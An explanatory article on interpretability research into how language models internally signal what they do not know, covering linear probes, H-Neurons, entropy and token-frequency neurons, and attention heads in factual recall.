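# Attention heads, neurons and tokens that signal what a language model does not know

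## What it means for a model to signal that it does not know

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training on a vast amount of text lets it answer many factual questions without looking anything up. When asked for a fact that its training did not supply, it often produces a hallucination, a wrong answer in the same fluent and confident wording as its correct ones.

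A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from what it learned in training and the questions it cannot. Since about 2022, researchers have found quantities inside models that predict, with fair success, which side of that line a question falls on. Any such quantity is a knowledge-boundary signal. Software that monitors the signal could flag a doubtful answer before a user relies on it. Researchers disagree about where in the model the signal is located. Some trace it to a few small parts that they can identify individually, others to a pattern spread across the model's whole internal state.

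### Drawing the boundary

A model may answer one wording of a question correctly and miss another, so the definition depends on which wordings count. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, place a fact inside the boundary if the model gives the right answer, with a probability above some threshold, under at least one phrasing. Nobody can try every phrasing, so the measured boundary depends on how thoroughly the researcher searches. With one random phrasing per fact, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model answered 23.7% of KAssess, a set of facts from Wikidata. Counting a fact as known if any of several paraphrases worked raised the figure to 50.0%, and prompts that an optimisation algorithm had tuned for each fact raised it to 69.8%. On a set of false facts, the algorithm drew out the target answer only 3.4% of the time, about as often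 as ordinary paraphrases did (3.3%), which suggests that it rarely works by putting the answer into the prompt.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes two boundaries. The outward boundary contains what a model gets right under every phrasing tested, and the parametric boundary contains what it would get right under at least one possible phrasing. Most detection methods target the outward boundary.

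To build a detector, a researcher also needs to label each question by whether the model knows the answer, and there are four different labels for this. The most common is correctness, which the researcher measures by asking the model the question and grading its answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) define mastery of a fact this way in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. The label is easy to obtain but somewhat noisy. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purging the Gray Zone* that it counts lucky guesses as knowledge and formatting failures as ignorance. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, add the case of a right answer to which the model assigned a low probability, so that it might well answer differently on a second attempt. They put these uncertain answers in a separate class between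 knowing and not knowing.

A model is familiar with something a question names, such as a person, town or film, if the training text contained enough about it for the model to process its name differently from an invented one.

Answerability is about whether anyone could answer a question. The survey's term for the case where no one could is "model-agnostic unknown" knowledge. Some papers instead use "unanswerable" to describe the limits of one model. Yin and colleagues apply it to facts that a given model misses under every phrasing, and Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, apply it to questions that a given model cannot confidently answer. The word is better kept for questions that no one could answer.

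The last label is behaviour, meaning whether the model answers or declines. Developers can change this without teaching the model the missing facts. An and colleagues compared a Llama 3 model that they only prompted to abstain when uncertain with the same model after training on examples that replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know" rather than with the correct answers. They scored, from 0 to 100, how well the model's refusals matched the questions it had originally got wrong. With training, the score rose from 35.3 to 71.6 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 5.6 to 58.2 on a set of science exam questions.

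The question "What is the population of Tiztoutine?" shows how the four labels differ. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses this Moroccan town to show how a model can start a sentence about a population figure that was never in its training data. Suppose a model's training data included the town and its country but not the town's population, and the model produces a wrong number.

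| Label | What the researcher checks | Verdict on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the model's answer right? | Not known: the number is a wrong guess |
| Familiarity | Has the model stored facts about the town? | Known |
| Answerability | Could anyone answer? | Answerable: someone can count the inhabitants |
| Behaviour | Does the model answer or decline? | Answers |

A familiarity detector would not flag the hallucination. Correctness is the label closest to the knowledge boundary as defined above. The other three labels are proxies for it, and a signal that tracks one of them may not track the boundary.

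### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the models that Azaria and Mitchell studied), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the picture that most later work adopts, in which each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer adds to without overwriting. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one position is a hidden state.

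Attention heads and neurons are the two kinds of unit that add to the hidden state. An attention head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a transformed vector from each, and adds the weighted sum to the hidden state at the current position. Only heads carry information from one token to another. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and applies a non-linear function to each resulting number. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron has an output vector, fixed in training, which the layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to the neuron's activation.

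Since everything arrives by addition, the hidden state at a given position after layer $l$ is a plain sum. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified,

$$x^{l} = x^{0} + \sum_{k \le l}\sum_{h} \mathrm{Attn}^{k,h} + \sum_{k \le l}\sum_{u} n^{k}_{u}\, v^{k}_{u}$$

Here $x^{0}$ is the token's starting vector, $\mathrm{Attn}^{k,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $k$, $n^{k}_{u}$ is the activation of neuron $u$ in that layer, and $v^{k}_{u}$ is the neuron's output vector.

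Now take a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is $s = w \cdot x^{l} + b$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Multiplying a sum by $w$ is the same as multiplying each part and then adding, so

$$s = b + w \cdot x^{0} + \sum_{k \le l}\sum_{h} w \cdot \mathrm{Attn}^{k,h} + \sum_{k \le l}\sum_{u} n^{k}_{u}\,(w \cdot v^{k}_{u})$$

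Each head and each neuron gets one term. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same method for the model's next-token scores and call it direct logit attribution. The only difference here is that the probe's weights replace the vector of a vocabulary word. A head's term splits further into one part for each token the head read from. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this finer split to study how models recall facts.

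In this algebra, whether a signal is localised or distributed is a matter of degree, with no set threshold between the two. Suppose that a probe's average score is 2 points higher on questions the model gets right than on questions it gets wrong. That gap is the sum of the gaps contributed by each component. A single neuron could supply 1.8 of the 2 points, or 100,000 neurons could supply 0.00002 each. A model with 4,096-number hidden states and the typical four neurons per coordinate has 327,680 neurons in its first 20 layers, enough for either case or anything in between. A signal can also fit both descriptions, because a single neuron's output is added to the residual stream, where a probe on the full hidden state can detect it.

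This decomposition attributes each contribution to the component that wrote it last, so if a head in layer 15 copies what neurons in layer 8 computed, the copy is attributed to the head. The attribution also depends on the probe, because equally accurate probes can have different weights. Finally, the sum is exact only before normalisation. Transformers rescale the hidden state before each block reads it, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. For one input, this factor is a constant and the score can still be split exactly, but the factor varies between inputs, so a component's share of the normalised score can change even when its own output does not.

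Attention weights are not terms in the sum. A head computes them by comparing positions and passing the resulting scores through softmax, a non-linear function that turns the scores into positive weights adding up to one. Each weight then multiplies a vector from another token, and that vector changes with the question. A neuron's activation also comes out of a non-linear function, but it multiplies a fixed output vector, so the formula can give it the fixed coefficient $w \cdot v^{k}_{u}$. An attention weight has no such coefficient. A detector that uses attention weights directly may still work well, even though it has no term of its own in a probe's score.

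Researchers look for single neurons and single heads but seldom for single coordinates of the hidden state, because those coordinates have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Individual neurons do have special significance, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately.

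### Probes, penalties and AUROC

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many labelled questions, record the activations and fit the probe's weights, leaving the model unchanged. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates and a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so an unrestricted probe can memorise its training questions. To limit this, researchers usually penalise large weights, and the fitting procedure balances that penalty against prediction error.

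An L2 penalty penalises the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to that sum, so the probe keeps many small weights. An L1 penalty penalises the sum of the absolute values, so small weights are penalised at the same rate per unit as large ones. Any weight that doesn't improve predictions enough to offset its penalty drops to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of nonzero weights. A sparse probe uses this method to select H-Neurons, the feed-forward neurons that predict hallucination in the best-known case for localisation.

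The penalty used to train a probe affects which neurons it selects. Suppose two neurons always fire together and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L2 penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for an even split and 1 if all the weight is on one neuron, so the probe uses both. The L1 penalty is 1 for every split, so the probe may keep either neuron alone. A sparse list can therefore leave out neurons that carry the same information as those on it, and a second search might return a different list.

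The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a model might answer three questions correctly and two wrongly. If a probe gives the correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 is only 3 out of 5, because the 0.4 and the 0.6 both fall on the wrong side. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score would not change it.

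Neither measure establishes causation. Suppose that a neuron fires on rare place names. Models get rare places wrong more often, so the neuron's activity predicts errors, but silencing it would not give the model the facts it lacks. Conversely, a head that the model needs to produce any answer may be equally active on every question, in which case its activity predicts nothing. To establish a cause, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. They may set the activation to zero, replace it with its average, or copy in its value from another input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model into states it never enters in normal use, and that later components sometimes compensate for the change, so even an intervention can be misleading about what a component normally does.

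### First results, 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked whether a model can predict its own success before it answers. They drew 30 answers to each question from Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, then trained an added output to predict, from the question alone, what fraction were correct. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". On held-out TriviaQA questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. The same classifier, trained only on trivia, scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on a task of completing passages. Because they fine-tuned the entire model along with the new output, the results show what a model can learn to report, but not whether an unmodified model already carries the signal.

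P(IK) does not strictly track the knowledge boundary either, because it covers answers the model can find in the prompt as well as those it learned in training. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article preceded the question.

Kadavath and colleagues also recognized that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data, and looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was about 0.06 higher on the questions that only it got right, which is weak evidence that P(IK) contains model-specific information.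 A second experiment had mixed results. Classifiers trained to predict A's successes scored 0.863 whether they were initialized from A or from B, while those trained to predict B's successes scored 0.872 when initialized from B and 0.846 when initialized from A.

Azaria and Mitchell read a model's hidden states without changing the model. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, fed them to OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then trained a small non-linear network to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states from five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT and 83% for LLaMA2. Asking OPT whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy, slightly above chance.

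Their label is whether a statement written by somebody else is true, which only indirectly shows whether the model could have answered a question. The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had generated itself, with an accuracy of 64% and an AUROC of 0.76 at the best layer. This was partly because of the cut-off, as in the five-question example, and a better cut-off raised accuracy to 71%. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, and Azaria and Mitchell say they have no good guess why.

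Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements. A follow-up study, described in *Truth is Universal* (2024), concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in such statements but not in others. The practical result still holds for familiar kinds of statement, but the follow-up weakens the inference, suggested by the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, that the classifier had found the model's own record of what is true.

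### Where the signal might sit

Researchers first trained classifiers on the whole hidden state and did not ask which components had produced the useful part. Later researchers did ask, and they disagree. Some hold that a very small set of feed-forward neurons carries the signal. Others give the main role to attention heads, which move a stored fact to the place where the answer begins. A third, distributed view is that the signal is a direction in the hidden state to which a great many heads and neurons contribute, so any short list would include only some of them.

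Claims about tokens are compatible with any of these views. The sum above describes one position in the text, and a researcher has to pick that position before dividing up the score. Finding that the signal is strongest at the tokens that state the answer doesn't settle which components put it there.

There is a similar dispute about where a model stores facts. Wang and colleagues contrast the hypothesis that knowledge resides in separate regions of a model with the hypothesis that it resides in the connections between them. Resolving this dispute would not show where the signal is, because the part of a model that would store Tiztoutine's population need not be the part that signals that this fact is missing.

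## The case for individual neurons

The best-known evidence for a localised signal concerns feed-forward neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for neurons whose activity separates hallucinated answers from correct ones. In each model, they found a set containing at most 0.04% of the neurons that does this with 70% to 84% accuracy on trivia questions. They named these neurons H-Neurons. H-Neurons are not the same as "knowledge neurons", an older term for neurons that researchers credit with storing individual facts.

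A year earlier, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had also identified single neurons, but without starting from wrong answers. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, they worked out how certain neurons in a model's last layer raise or lower the confidence of its output.

### Collecting right and wrong answers

Gao and colleagues began by having a model answer TriviaQA questions ten times each, with random sampling so that the answers could differ. They kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. A refusal such as "I don't know" did not count as a wrong answer. This left 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong.

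The filter removes most of the lucky guesses that make the correctness label noisy. It also removes the questions a model only sometimes gets right. The questions it always misses are probably about more obscure things than the ones it always gets right, so a neuron that merely fires on obscure names could still be selected.

Most words in an answer state no fact. In "The answer is Paris", for example, only "Paris" can be wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark the exact answer tokens in each response, so they could compare a neuron's activity on those tokens with its activity on the surrounding words.

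### Measuring one neuron's contribution

A neuron's raw activation is a poor measure of its influence, because the layer multiplies it by an output vector that may be long or short. Gao and colleagues therefore used CETT, a measure from earlier research on efficient language models. It is the length of what the neuron adds to its layer's output, divided by the length of the whole output. For neuron $j$ at token $t$,

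$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert n_{j,t}\, v_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_i n_{i,t}\, v_i \rVert}$$

where $n_{j,t}$ is the neuron's activation, $v_j$ is its output vector, and the sum runs over every neuron in the layer.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and outputs two numbers. Neuron A has an activation of 6 and the output vector (0.5, 0), so it adds (3, 0), which has length 3. Neuron B has an activation of 2 and the output vector (0, 2), so it adds (0, 4), which has length 4. The layer's output is (3, 4), which has length 5. A's CETT is therefore 3/5 = 0.6 and B's is 4/5 = 0.8, although A's activation is three times as large. The two values add to 1.4, so CETT is not a share of a fixed total. In a real layer, with more than 10,000 neurons, nearly all the values are tiny.

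CETT is a ratio of lengths, so it doesn't record the sign of a neuron's activation. If B's activation changed from 2 to −2, B would push the hidden state in the opposite direction, but its CETT would stay at 0.8. A neuron's term in a linear probe on the hidden state does change sign with the activation. A neuron's CETT could therefore be a good predictor even if the neuron added nothing useful to such a probe, and the reverse is also possible.

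### Training the sparse probe

For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. Each response thus gives two lists of numbers, and each list has one entry per neuron. They gave the label 1 only to the answer-token lists from hallucinated responses. Everything else got a 0: the answer tokens of correct responses, and the non-answer tokens of correct and hallucinated responses alike. (The labelling equation printed in the paper has correct answers as 1 and hallucinated ones as 0, but the text and the later use of the weights only make sense with the labels as given here.)

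With the extra negatives, a neuron that fires on every factual claim gets no weight, because it is just as active when the claim is true. A neuron that fires throughout a response also gets no weight, because it is just as active on "The answer is". The remaining neurons should be active when the model is stating a false answer.

They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty and took the neurons with positive weights as the H-Neurons. They tried a range of penalty strengths and chose the one with the highest sum of two scores, the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The second score discourages selecting neurons that the model needs for ordinary tasks. The size of an H-Neuron set is therefore a compromise between detecting errors and preserving the model's performance, so it cannot be taken as a count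 of the neurons that carry information about errors.

The small numbers also warrant caution because an L1 probe generally keeps no more nonzero weights than it has training examples. Two lists from each of 2,000 responses make 4,000 examples. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study, has about 2.3 million feed-forward neurons, so the probe could have kept at most 0.17% of them, regardless of how hallucination works. Since the method guaranteed a small fraction, the actual finding is how accurate the few neurons it kept were.

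### How well H-Neurons detect errors

Gao and colleagues tested the probe under harder conditions than those used in training. They sampled one response per question, kept equal numbers of correct and hallucinated responses, and gave the probe only the answer tokens. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which cover general knowledge, and BioASQ, which covers biomedicine. They also wrote questions about things that do not exist, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap". For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

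The table gives the accuracy with H-Neurons, then the accuracy with random neurons in brackets. Guessing would score 50%. The paper reports only the proportion of neurons each probe used, so the counts below are that proportion multiplied by the model's number of layers and the width of its feed-forward layers. The table shows a range where the published proportion is too coarse to give a single count.

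| Model | Neurons used | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | about 160 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7–19 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | about 35 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | about 240 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
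| Llama-3.1-8B | 7–11 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12–34 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

H-Neurons beat random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by 7 to 38 percentage points. Accuracy is 6 to 16 points lower on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA, and 3 to 12 points lower on BioASQ, but it stays well above chance. A probe that had only memorised features of the TriviaQA questions would not transfer this well, especially to biomedical questions, which have their own vocabulary.

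The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the H-Neurons score 43.1%, which is worse than chance, and random neurons score 50.6%. This result contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that H-Neurons do better in all models and settings. Roughly ten neurons may be too few to cover a kind of error that was absent from training. Another possible cause is the cut-off, which was learned on trivia answers and may not suit invented entities.

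The high scores in the same column also need careful interpretation. A question about an invented medicine has no correct answer, so a faithful response must decline or object. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting whether the model refused or answered, which is probably much easier than telling true answers from false ones. This may be why even random neurons reach 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

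Random neurons do surprisingly well in the other columns too. In Llama-3.3-70B, a few dozen neurons picked at random from 2.3 million classify 68.4% of TriviaQA cases correctly, so a great many neurons must carry information about errors. H-Neurons carry it much better than average, but the table gives no reason to think they are the only good ones, particularly as an L1 probe can leave out neurons that duplicate the ones it selects. Random neurons are also a weak baseline for a detector, weaker than a probe on the full hidden state.

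### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of ordinary text, then tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Gao and colleagues ran two tests to find out whether H-Neurons appear only at the second stage.

They tested the probes trained on the instruction-tuned models, without retraining, on the corresponding base models. Base models don't naturally answer questions, so they added "Answer:" after each question and cut off the output at the first line break. They measured AUROC this time because tuning shifts the overall level of the activations, which would make any fixed threshold unreliable. The probes did clearly better than chance for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, with AUROC above 0.86 for both Mistral models on TriviaQA.

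The other test compared the neurons' weights before and after tuning. Gao and colleagues measured how much the direction of each neuron's input weights and output vector had changed, combined the two measurements, and ranked all the model's neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). Neurons unrelated to tuning would average 0.5. H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, a statistically significant difference from 0.5.

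The base-model result is good evidence that the predictive activity exists before instruction tuning. If tuning had created the pattern the probe relies on, a probe fitted to the tuned model would probably not work on the base model. A probe trained directly on the base model might still select other neurons.

The evidence from weights is weaker. An average of 0.97 is striking, but 0.58 is only a little above what unrelated neurons would give. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that the layer computes from the hidden state, one using gate weights and the other using up weights. Gao and colleagues compared the up weights but not the gate weights. A neuron whose own weights stay fixed can also behave differently if tuning changes the layers that feed it.

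Gao and colleagues also attribute H-Neurons to the training objective. They argue that next-token prediction rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, so a model without the relevant fact has to learn to make something up. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it. A test could follow the neurons through successive stages of pretraining or compare models trained with different objectives.

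### Entropy neurons

Gao and colleagues found that amplifying H-Neurons makes models more willing to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions, but they did not show how the neurons' output vectors cause this. The mechanism is known in much more detail for the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied.

The case for individual neurons concerns the last few steps of the computation. After the final layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an output (or unembedding) matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely.

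Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, whose output vectors are unusually long but barely affect the relative sizes of the logits. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that does nothing should not have kept them. Gurnee and colleagues called these entropy neurons, because changing their activations altered the entropy of the output more than changing other neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues set out to explain how these neurons affect entropy.

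GPT-2 Small's output matrix turns the hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers, into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition of this matrix to rank the directions of the hidden state by how strongly each one changes the logits. They found that the effect drops almost to zero for about the last dozen directions, which they call an effective null space. Six entropy neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into this space.

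What a neuron adds in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it does make the vector longer. The final LayerNorm divides the vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates, which brings every vector to about the same length. If part of that length lies in these directions, less is left for the directions that affect the logits.

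Suppose the hidden state has length 10, all of it in directions that the matrix maps to logits, and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes √(100 + 300) = 20. Normalisation brings this back to the standard length, so the part that the matrix maps to logits ends up half as long as it would have been, and every logit is halved. If three candidate tokens had logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities were 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the model is less confident in the top one.

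To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the actual next token. They then repeated this with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements hardly differed. For the six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in other models of up to 7 billion parameters. LayerNorm rescaling accounts for around 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but around 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

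Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) effectively tested the mechanism independently in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each LayerNorm, one at a time, with division by a fixed number. In the original GPT-2 Medium, setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average raised the loss. In the version without LayerNorm, the same three neurons were still identifiable from their weights, but setting them to their averages had no effect, as the mechanism predicts.

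The altered model was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons explains all of this difference. The altered model still predicted text nearly as well as the original, so entropy neurons aren't essential to getting the next token right.

Entropy neurons also illustrate the problem that normalisation causes when one splits a score into contributions. If the scale is held fixed, these neurons appear to do almost nothing. Baroni and colleagues measured this kind of error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small and found that the fixed-scale estimate of a head's direct effect was off by an average of 49% of the effect's size.

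### What an entropy neuron responds to

Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer. Its activity in effect hedges the model's predictions. It slightly increases the loss on tokens the model would have predicted correctly, and greatly reduces it on the few tokens where the model was confident and wrong. In one passage, the model gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes". The text continued differently, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

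The neuron is most active on repeated text. When a sequence occurs for the second time, the model can predict it almost perfectly by copying. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the repeat, held the neuron's activation down to its average from the first occurrence. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, which means the neuron normally makes the model much less certain that the repetition will continue.

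Stolfo and colleagues also traced the neuron's input to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They disabled the top three induction heads in GPT-2 Small by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling one of them clearly lowered the neuron's activation, and disabling all three brought it close to its level on unrepeated text. The neuron that lowers the model's confidence is thus in the last layer, but it depends on heads in layers 5 and 6 to detect the repetition. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses this link to motivate a study of whether entropy neurons influence how much a model copies from its prompt when the prompt conflicts with what it learned in training.

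This makes it hard to use such a neuron as an error detector. During a repeat, its activity is high but the model is nearly always right, so treating high activity as a warning would produce false alarms there.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found a second way in which last-layer neurons adjust confidence. A model with no information about what comes next can still do better than guessing uniformly by predicting the unigram distribution, which gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training text. In Pythia-410M, a model whose training text is public, predictions with higher entropy tend to be closer to the unigram distribution (the correlation between entropy and distance is −0.63).

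Token-frequency neurons move the output towards or away from the unigram distribution by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the natural logs of their frequencies differ by 6.9. A neuron that adds 0.1 times log frequency to each logit therefore raises the common token's logit by 0.69 relative to the rare one's, which doubles the odds of the common token relative to the rare one.

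The ablation test follows the same pattern as before. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated the measurement while holding constant the part of the logits that tracks frequency. For the five neurons they examined in detail, the effect was substantially smaller in the second measurement, which means that much of it must pass through that part.

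One of the five, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M, brings the output closer to the unigram distribution and lowers the model's confidence. Surprisingly, it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. According to Stolfo and colleagues, the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so moving towards the true frequencies means making common tokens less likely.

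Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that these neurons are one part of a simpler structure. They found a single direction in the final hidden state which, when multiplied by the output matrix, approximately reproduces the log frequencies of all common tokens. Any final hidden state is then some multiple $\lambda$ of this direction plus a remainder at right angles to it, and the model's probability for a token $w$ becomes

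$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{unigram}}(w)^{\lambda} \, L(w)$$

where $L(w)$ is the part that comes from the remainder. At $\lambda = 1$ the token frequencies count in full, and at $\lambda = 0$ they drop out. On passages from Wikipedia, $\lambda$ starts high and falls as the passage gives the model more to go on. It stays high if the words are in random order, and jumps back up if the text switches to another article halfway.

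On this account, a neuron or attention head affects the model's reliance on frequencies only to the extent that its output vector points along the direction. This is the distributed view, which describes the mechanism as a direction that any component can write to rather than as a list of neurons. Liu and colleagues support it by showing that no single coordinate of the hidden state dominates the direction. In the Llama and Pythia models, the ten largest coordinates make up only 15% to 34% of its squared length. But this doesn't settle how many feed-forward neurons are involved, because one neuron's output vector can point along a direction that is spread over thousands of coordinates. To find out, one would need to add up what each neuron and head contributes to $\lambda$.

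$\lambda$ also may not have much to do with missing facts. In one example from Liu and colleagues, it is higher for "In this world, we can find the ..." than for "In the Louvre, we can find the ...", but nobody could complete the first sentence with certainty, however much they knew. Conversely, a question about the population of Tiztoutine clearly calls for a number, so $\lambda$ might be low even if the model has not learned which number.

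### Prediction without mechanism, mechanism without prediction

Gao and colleagues searched for neurons that predict wrong answers, and they report how often H-Neurons correctly identify a wrong answer to a factual question, on several datasets and against a baseline. They have not established what the neurons compute, and the obscure-names explanation has not been ruled out. Stolfo and colleagues identified their neurons by mechanism, tracing the effect of an entropy neuron from its activation to the final probabilities and checking each step by intervening. But they measured confidence about the next token in ordinary text and left question answering to future research. There is no basis for calling entropy or token-frequency neurons knowledge-boundary signals until someone measures how well they separate right from wrong factual answers.

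Individual neurons may be of limited use for that. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes adjusting the confidence of the output, which Stolfo and colleagues demonstrated, from computing how confident to be while producing an answer. The induction experiment fits this distinction, since the heads acted many layers before the neuron responded.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares entropy neurons in base models with those in the same models after further training. The models differ in confidence, but they have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so these neurons cannot explain the difference. Similarly, if the weights of H-Neurons barely change when tuning alters how readily a model admits ignorance, the change probably comes from other components or from what those components feed to the H-Neurons.

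The two groups of neurons might overlap. An entropy neuron has a long output vector, so its CETT would be high whenever it was active, and the H-Neuron probe could have selected it. The H-Neurons paper does not check for this overlap. For any H-Neurons in the last layer, an easy check would be to compute how much of each neuron's output vector lies in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero.

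## The case for individual attention heads

A question usually names its subject some distance before the answer begins, and only attention heads can carry what the model has stored about the subject to the position that produces the answer. If the model has nothing stored, the heads that normally retrieve the fact should have less to copy or distribute their attention differently. This expected difference is the main reason to look for a knowledge-boundary signal in heads.

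### How heads take part in recalling a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall in a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model had to complete correctly ("Apple"). They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a band of neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which state the relation ("is owned by"), in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%.

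Geva and colleagues used these and further experiments to describe recall in three steps. First, early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. When the researchers converted that hidden state into scores for vocabulary words, nearly half of the top 50 were associated with the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 lowered that share by about 88%. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick one attribute out of the subject's hidden state and write it to the position where the answer begins.

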